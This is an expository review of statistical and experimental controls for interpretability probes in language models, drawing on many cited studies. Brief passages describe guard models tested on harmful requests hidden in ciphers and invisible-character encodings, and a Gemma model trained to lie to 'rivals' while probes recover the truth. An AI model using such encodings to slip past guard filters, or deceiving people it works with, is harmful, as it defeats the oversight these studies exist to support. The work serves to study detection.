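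## Random labels and untrained networks

Two common controls keep the whole prompt, including the key evidence. One trains the probe on random labels, and the other trains it on activations from an untrained network. The table compares both controls with removing the evidence.

| Control | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The labels the probe learns | Can the probe memorise arbitrary labels? |
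| Untrained network | The model's weights | Did training produce what the probe finds? |
| Evidence-removed prompt | The prompt | Does the readout need the evidence? |

A probe can pass the random-label and untrained-network controls without depending on the clue. Suppose that in most of the two-suspect stories, the culprit is the suspect with the lower-status job. A trained model probably represents the status of jobs, while an untrained one doesn't. A probe that picks out the lower-status suspect would then do well on the real labels and badly on random labels or an untrained network. The third control, deleting or changing the clue, would reveal that the probe doesn't depend on it.

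### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe has found information in a model's activations or has just learned the task. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might get tag 12 in every sentence.

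selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity. However, high accuracy on random labels shows only that a probe can memorise, which doesn't establish that it did so on the real task.

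Because each word keeps its random label, a probe that memorises the labels can apply them to new sentences. If every occurrence had its own random label, even a perfect memoriser would score at chance on new text. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses ordinary shuffled labels, which have the same limitation. Its probes sort prompts into three classes by the state of their evidence, with 69% to 91% accuracy across 13 models. With shuffled labels, they averaged 33.2%, almost exactly chance. The real labels therefore match something in the activations, but this result doesn't measure how much the probes can memorise.

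Like Kong and Li's permutation test, this control can't expose a shortcut in the wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 items that several studies had used to measure whether models recognise tests. The test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so their surface form largely separates them. A direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. To check for such shortcuts, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* pairs shuffled labels with a classifier that receives only short letter sequences from the text.

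### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to using a task that gives each word a fixed random label. Fixed labels remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the random task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words.

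They also rejected the choice between finding information and learning the task. In their view, a probe estimates how much information an activation contains about a label, and a more accurate probe gives a better estimate. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train and compare the activation with the word alone:

gain = H(T | word) − H(T | activation)

For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits at the start, 0.39 given a standard vector for the word, and 0.23 given an activation from the language model BERT. BERT's gain over the word vector was therefore only 0.16 bits in English, and the estimated gain was positive in just 5 of 11 languages. Estimates from limited data can be negative even though the true gain can't. Most of what a probe needs for this task is therefore in the word itself. This comparison resembles evidence removal, since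 the word vector withholds the rest of the sentence.

The same theory implies that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about the model. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that what matters may be how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave open how to measure this. Selectivity is at least a crude attempt to measure it.

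*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the random-label control is irrelevant to probes that count characters, because a token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling. This is convincing only if the test words are new to the probe. Otherwise, the probe could memorise each word's count, just as it could memorise a fixed random label for each word.

### Random labels also test the model

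Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random task, since there is no reason for a model to represent arbitrary labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a short series of vectors placed before the text so that the model itself outputs the label.

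| Method | Trained, real labels | Trained, random labels | Untrained, real labels | Untrained, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on random labels fell for all three methods when the network was untrained, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. To learn that "brand" has tag 7, a probe must identify the word from its activation, and training the network apparently makes this easier.

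Prompting also ranks differently under the two controls. It is the worst of the three methods by selectivity in the trained model (19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe). But on the untrained network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn the least by itself. Neither control is a general measure of a probe's quality.

### Shuffling labels within a position

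In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted random labels to a different shortcut. They had models reason step by step and patched each activation from this reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the patched model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, then trained probes to predict this label on new questions from the same task.

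Activations early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One control gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. A second control shuffles the real labels across questions at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

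| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the probes can detect position to some extent, and the second shows that success rates by position account for little of the real score. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. They beat it in all 50 combinations of model and task.

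But shuffling among questions also breaks any link between the label and the question. A probe might recognise easy questions, whose activations recover the answer more often, without distinguishing useful activations from useless ones in the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling labels within each question would test this. The probe might also detect that the model is about to write its answer, since activations in these late layers largely determine the next word. (Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels had a different purpose, to build control directions for an intervention.)

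### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 false positives.

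*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reproduces this mistake with a BERT that has random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many features of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, before any correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The analogy is imperfect because an untrained network's activations depend on its input, whereas a dead salmon's brain doesn't respond to photographs. If a review contains "wonderful", some trace of that word will probably remain in the activations after the random layers, and a probe can learn to use it. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations but not this real information. It would be a mistake to infer from the probe's accuracy that the network had computed the sentiment.

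The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

For sentiment, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer. Their advantage over the random networks grew in later layers but was never significant. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the random networks. The test measures what training adds, so the other layers may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, much of which is available in the word vectors and survives random processing.

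How much of the network to randomise depends on the question. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations, and the random versions kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because both versions used trained word vectors, the comparison measures the contribution of the later layers rather than the full effect of training.

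The same choice probably explains much of the large gap between the earlier part-of-speech results. A linear probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors, but only 38.8% on the fully reset GPT-2. Training ELMo's later layers made little difference to accuracy but raised selectivity from 20.6 points in the untrained network to 26.0 in ELMo's first layer and 31.4 in its second. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layers, so the probe's success there is less likely to come from memorised words.

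Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained them on Pythia models and on randomised versions of the same models. A common automated score, which tests whether a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active, was similar for the trained and randomised models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and left them untrained. On one benchmark, these versions scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones.

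Untrained networks don't always produce convincing features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in individual dimensions of the activations, without training an autoencoder. It found none in untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 in an untrained Mistral, using one random initialisation per model.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

An explanation that beats every random network may still not be the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

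A researcher who sets B to 0 and finds that the output still equals X may conclude that A produces the output. Another who sets A to 0 can argue the same for B. More data won't show which explanation is right, because both predict every ordinary output perfectly. Choosing the simpler one doesn't help either, because they are equally simple.

A different intervention distinguishes between the explanations. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that includes only B is wrong because it predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that includes only A, so only the explanation that includes both remains.

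The backup components that complicate activation patching create the same ambiguity in real models, where researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one a method happens to return.

### From a feature's label to its effect

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates both claims in its title using language models. In one experiment, researchers fitted a mapping between the activations of two models and accepted it if either its predictions or a standard similarity score was good enough. The similarity score depends only on the two sets of activations, so randomly rotating the mapping didn't change the score. The test accepted 12 of the 20 deliberately useless mappings used as null controls, which revealed a flaw that could otherwise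 have gone unnoticed.

In another experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next word that was most overrepresented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common there as usual. They applied the same test to 16 null features, including random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real ones. The test rejected all 16, but even the noisy copies kept little of the original association. These nulls were therefore fairly easy to reject, and rejecting them didn't establish the claim being tested.

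The researchers then removed each real feature's contribution from the activations. If the feature's label describes what it does, removing it should harm predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions. They also removed control features that had different labels but were active about as often and as strongly.

| Features | Removal supports the label |
|---|---|
| 405 strongly associated features | 45% |
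| Matched controls | 0.5% |

The labels are informative, since removing another equally active feature almost never had the same effect. But for more than half of the accepted labels, the experiment did not support the claimed effect.

Some of those labels may still be right, because the removal test can miss real effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions chosen to influence the labelled word. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the control couldn't validate the test there. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, compared with 40% of the real features and none of the matched controls. If the test also missed 10% of the features' real effects, the true share would be about 44%. It may miss more, since a direction chosen for its effect is probably easier to detect than an ordinary feature. Activating features where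 they were normally silent supported 65% of the labels, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%.

Even a supported label doesn't establish what the feature responds to. A feature labelled "Paris" might depend on a mention of the Eiffel Tower, or it might be active before any French place name. Removing the feature could harm predictions of "Paris" in either case. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to change the landmark in the prompt and check whether the feature is still active.

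## When a chance-level result is informative

Suppose a readout identifies the culprit in 90% of two-suspect stories, but in only 50% after the researcher deletes the clue. The 50% is evidence that the readout depends on the clue only if the control could have scored higher had the stories contained a shortcut. The result must also come from enough stories, and the readout must still be able to work on the shortened prompts.

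### Controls that cannot leave chance

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) tested whether the activations of models that answer questions about video indicate that the evidence for a question has already appeared. Using timestamps of the evidence, they labelled a stretch of video "ready" if it contained all the evidence and "not ready" if it contained none. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation at the last prompt token.

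Their strictest test combines two questions about one video with two stretches of it, each containing the evidence for only one question:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| First stretch | Ready | Not ready |
| Second stretch | Not ready | Ready |

Over 1,208 such sets, the probe's AUROC was 0.727 (95% interval 0.710 to 0.745). When the video stayed the same and only the question changed, the probe scored the right question higher 66.1% of the time.

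A readout that depends only on the video must score exactly 0.5 here, because each stretch of video appears once as ready and once as not ready, so both classes get the same set of scores. Measuring 0.500 for brightness, motion or elapsed time therefore adds no evidence beyond the design, which already guarantees that the video alone cannot produce the 0.727. The evidence-only prompts in Kong and Li's benchmark gave the same kind of guarantee.

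The last token's vector before the first layer must also score 0.5, because every prompt ends with the same token and so this vector is identical for every video and question. Ben-Ami and colleagues note that this control cannot fail and should never serve as evidence on its own.

Controls that are guaranteed to score at chance can still expose mistakes. For video-only readouts, the guarantee holds only if the same trained probe scores both questions about a stretch of video. In a separate set of videos with added coloured objects, one way of splitting the data put one question in the training data and another question about identical frames in the test data. A probe on the raw visual input then scored 0.069, far below chance. It had presumably learned to label certain frames "not ready" from one question, and was then tested on the same frames labelled "ready" for the other. Keeping the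 pairs together brought the score back to 0.500.

### Baselines that can score above 0.5

In the other experiments, ready and not-ready examples contain different footage, so crude cues can help distinguish them. The table shows AUROCs for seven models on short accident clips, with two ways of choosing the not-ready examples.

| What predicts readiness | Not-ready clips from before the accident only | From before and after |
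|---|---|---|
| Probe on the models' activations | 0.790–0.941 | 0.733–0.905 |
| Elapsed time | 0.950 | 0.527 |
| Raw visual input | 0.686–0.819 | 0.579–0.683 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.491–0.508 | 0.467–0.506 |

When every not-ready clip comes from before the accident, a clock predicts the label better than any of the probes. The high probe scores in that column are therefore weak evidence. Drawing not-ready clips from both before and after the accident nearly eliminated the clock's advantage but lowered the probes' scores much less, so the probes depend on more than time.

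Another baseline, which used only brightness, contrast and motion, scored between 0.576 and 0.659 across four ways of choosing the not-ready clips. The weakest model scored 0.733, which is about 0.16 above its own baseline of this kind, a smaller margin than its 0.23 over 0.5.

A probe trained on shuffled labels can also score above 0.5. On a dataset that combined footage from four sources, one such probe reached 0.578. The share of ready examples ranged from 57% to 90% across the sources, and Ben-Ami and colleagues preserved these differences by shuffling labels only within each video. A probe can therefore score above 0.5 by learning to recognise the source.

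An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two equally large sources have 90% and 60% ready examples. Then the first source supplies 60% of all ready examples but only 20% of the not-ready ones. A probe that detects only the source ranks a random ready example above a random not-ready one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and ties with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though the labels within each source are random. The real probe's 0.827 on the mixed dataset should therefore be compared with 0.578.

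### What the shuffle preserves

A shuffle can also preserve too little. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined two guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it to the same requests in 19 encodings, such as ciphers and text with invisible characters. The table shows how many encodings passed each successive test. The number in parentheses is how many of those the guard's base model (the model its developers started from) could never decode.

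| Test | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Free permutation | 17 (at least 10) | 12 (at least 7) |
| Length-matched permutation | 6 (1) | 7 (3) |
| Control floor added | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |
| New requests added | 3 (0) | 4 (0) |

The free permutation test shuffles the harmful and harmless labels among all requests. The harmful requests were longer, averaging 86 characters compared with 74, and length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.654. The encodings preserve this length difference, but a free shuffle breaks the link between length and label, so a probe that depends only on length can beat the shuffled scores. The length-matched test shuffles labels only among requests of similar length, so its shuffled scores include whatever length contributes.

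Passing this stricter test doesn't show that a guard decoded anything. With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. The probe on Llama Guard reached that minimum for one Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, although the base model never decoded it. The probe had presumably found some surface feature other than length.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a floor equal to the mean plus two standard deviations of the probe's AUROCs on the encodings that the base model could never decode. An encoding had to score above this floor.

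The zeros in parentheses after this step look like a perfect record, but they are partly built in. The undecodable encodings are the same ones that set the floor, and the procedure rules them out before comparing scores. For one guard, an undecodable encoding would in fact have exceeded the floor. The fall from at least 10 false positives to 1 under length matching is better evidence, because that test makes no use of the base model's decoding ability. (Calling these false positives assumes that a guard can't decode what its base model can't.)

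The last test used new requests because the probe had trained on plain-text versions of the original ones and could recognise them. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Recognition had added 0.147 to 0.238 to the AUROC for seven combinations of guard and readable encoding, but at most 0.048 for the encodings that set the floor. The floor could not reveal this bias because a probe can recognise a request only if the guard has at least partly decoded it.

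Zhang and colleagues call the encodings that failed "unmeasured" rather than "undecoded". A linear probe at one position may miss content that the guard represents in some other way.

### How close to chance the score is

A score can also be at chance because the test was too small to show anything else. If a readout is right on k of n independent stories, p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy is:

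[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 200 of 400 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0 of 49 | 0 to 0.07 |

If the readout is right on 20 of 40 stories without the clue, its true accuracy on such stories could be as high as 65%. If it scores 90% with the clue, its specificity, the difference between the two accuracies, could be 25 points instead of 40. Testing ten times as many stories would make the confidence interval about a third as wide.

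The formula assumes independent examples. Kong and Li's result, 0 of 49 pairs recovered, has an upper bound near 0.07 only if the 49 pairs are independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a null result from 195 measurements, which could rule out effects above about 0.335 standard deviations if they were independent. But the measurements came from only 75 prompts. In the worst case, where measurements from the same prompt are completely redundant, the limit rises to about 0.54.

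A non-significant difference from chance doesn't show that a score is at chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an equivalence test that can support that claim. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets a margin for differences from chance that are too small to matter. The score counts as equivalent to chance if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. If chance is 50% and the margin is 5 percentage points either way, a score of 200 correct out of 400 stories passes the test, with an interval of 46% to 54%, but 20 out of 40 fails, with an interval of 37% to 63%. Even if the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a study needs about 860 stories to have an 80% chance of passing with this margin.

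*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests for position effects in a sycophancy benchmark, with a margin of 4.5 points. For one model, 196 free-form questions were enough to bound the effect within that margin, so the paper reports a confirmed null. On a smaller set of multiple-choice questions, the effect could only be bounded within 15.2 points, so the paper calls that result unresolved.

If nobody chose a margin in advance, the data can still show which effects are too large to be plausible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence. It also reports the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect a study would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the hotel stories, that is 22 points with 40 stories and 7 with 400. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail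 silently, the differences in six control experiments were at most 2.6 points. But with 50 to 114 pairs in each experiment, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 17 to 23 points.

### Testing the difference itself

Researchers sometimes report that a readout is significantly above chance with the evidence but not without it, which does not show that the evidence made a difference. Suppose a readout is right on 27 of 40 stories with the clue (interval 0.52 to 0.80) and on 20 of the same 40 without it (0.35 to 0.65). Only the first interval excludes 0.5, but the two overlap from 0.52 to 0.65.

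The direct test counts the stories whose outcome changed. If 8 were right only with the clue and 1 only without it, an exact test gives p = 0.04. If 16 were right only with the clue and 9 only without it, the total scores are the same but p = 0.23. In the second case, the clue often changes the readout's answer but doesn't consistently make it right. The separate scores can't distinguish these cases, so a report should include the paired counts or an interval for the difference.

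### Precise nulls for the wrong quantity

A larger sample doesn't help if the readout measures the wrong thing. Some questions in *Have I Seen Enough?* need evidence from several moments in a video. Ben-Ami and colleagues first correlated the probe's score with the number of these moments shown so far, adjusting for how much of the video had played. The correlation was −0.009 (interval −0.058 to 0.039), which an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 would have counted as a null result.

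The number of moments is a poor measure of readiness because some questions need only one moment and others need five. Using the share of required moments instead, with the same probe and data, gave a correlation of 0.378.

In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the true bit t and the prescribed answer a are identical in every conversation with an ally, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore be tracking either one. With a rival, a = 1 − t, so a probe that tracks t should give the opposite output from one that tracks a.

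Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of examples in reverse. The same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, where t and a sometimes differ, recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

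Aliasing can also produce a score of exactly 0.5. Suppose a probe computes t + a. This equals 2t with allies, which separates the two bits perfectly, but it is always 1 with rivals, so the probe is at chance even though the activations contain the truth. Jayabahu found scores nearer to 0.5 in the version of the game where the model had to infer the bit. Probes trained on allies scored between 0.374 and 0.551 across the sampled layers. In a larger run of the same setup, probes trained on both kinds of conversation were at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the model.

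The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. In the main version, the prompt also states the bit, so the probe may recover only a retained copy of it. Neither caveat affects the conclusion that the information was present when the first probe failed.

### Deleting what a probe can find

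A related problem is that deleting the direction a probe uses can leave the information in the activations, where a refitted probe can recover it. In Jiang's experiments, 58 of 60 trained models still had probe accuracy within 0.02 of the original value after losing the single direction that a probe had used. Good performance after such a deletion therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the information.

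Jiang therefore deleted one direction, trained a new probe, deleted its direction too, and continued until the probes fell to chance or the total reached 100 directions. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. On two tasks, tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones and tracking rearrangements of three items, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions.

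On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the random control changed the interpretation. The model has only 128 dimensions, so deleting 100 random directions removed 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting 32 directions gave a more informative comparison. In the transformer, deleting the probes' directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random ones removed 4%.

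A probe can score at chance even when the information is still present. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from a model's last layer, a new probe scored 0.514 on a task where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The answer had to come from the edited activations, so they presumably still held the information in a form that a linear probe could not recover.

### A positive control on the edited prompt

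A readout that works on the original prompt may fail on the evidence-removed prompt because the edit disturbed the readout itself. A positive control therefore has to use the edited prompt and take the readout at the same position. In the hotel story, a researcher could keep the neutral sentence about the harbour and add "Boris confessed" before the final question. If the readout then returns Boris, the neutral sentence hasn't disabled the readout. If it still fails, its failure without the confession is uninformative.

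When a researcher trains a new probe on the edited prompts, the positive control can be a property the prompts still contain, such as which suspect is the manager. The probe should have the same number of training examples as before. If it can't learn this property either, it may have failed to find the culprit because it had too little data.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that failed. The measurement scored how much a direction in a model's activations overlapped with a set of directions related to moral judgement. At the token just before the model's reply, a low score for the direction related to refusal would have suggested that refusal has little to do with morality. But moral directions left out of the set, which should have scored high, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile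 for random directions (0.557).

Activations at this token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even an unrelated direction overlaps substantially with any three of them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the measurement can't show absence at that position, although it works at the tokens of the request.

A positive control should ideally include effects of several known sizes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tests its measure on two shortcuts that had damaged a model's output by different amounts in earlier work. The measure detected both and ranked them correctly, although the sizes differed from the predictions by about a factor of two. A researcher could similarly replace the confession in a prompt with weaker hints and find the weakest one that the readout still detects.

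In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered language models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test bounded any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara also ran two positive controls. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in the same task, so the task could detect success. Linear probes identified the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in two of the original models, so those models' activations contained the information.

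The bound is probably narrow more because the models' answers were repetitive than because there were many runs. If the answers had varied freely, the same number of pairs would have given a bound of roughly 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so the AUROC for that answer is exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence was lower after a change and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The equivalence result therefore applies to the models' yes-or-no answers, not to everything they reported.
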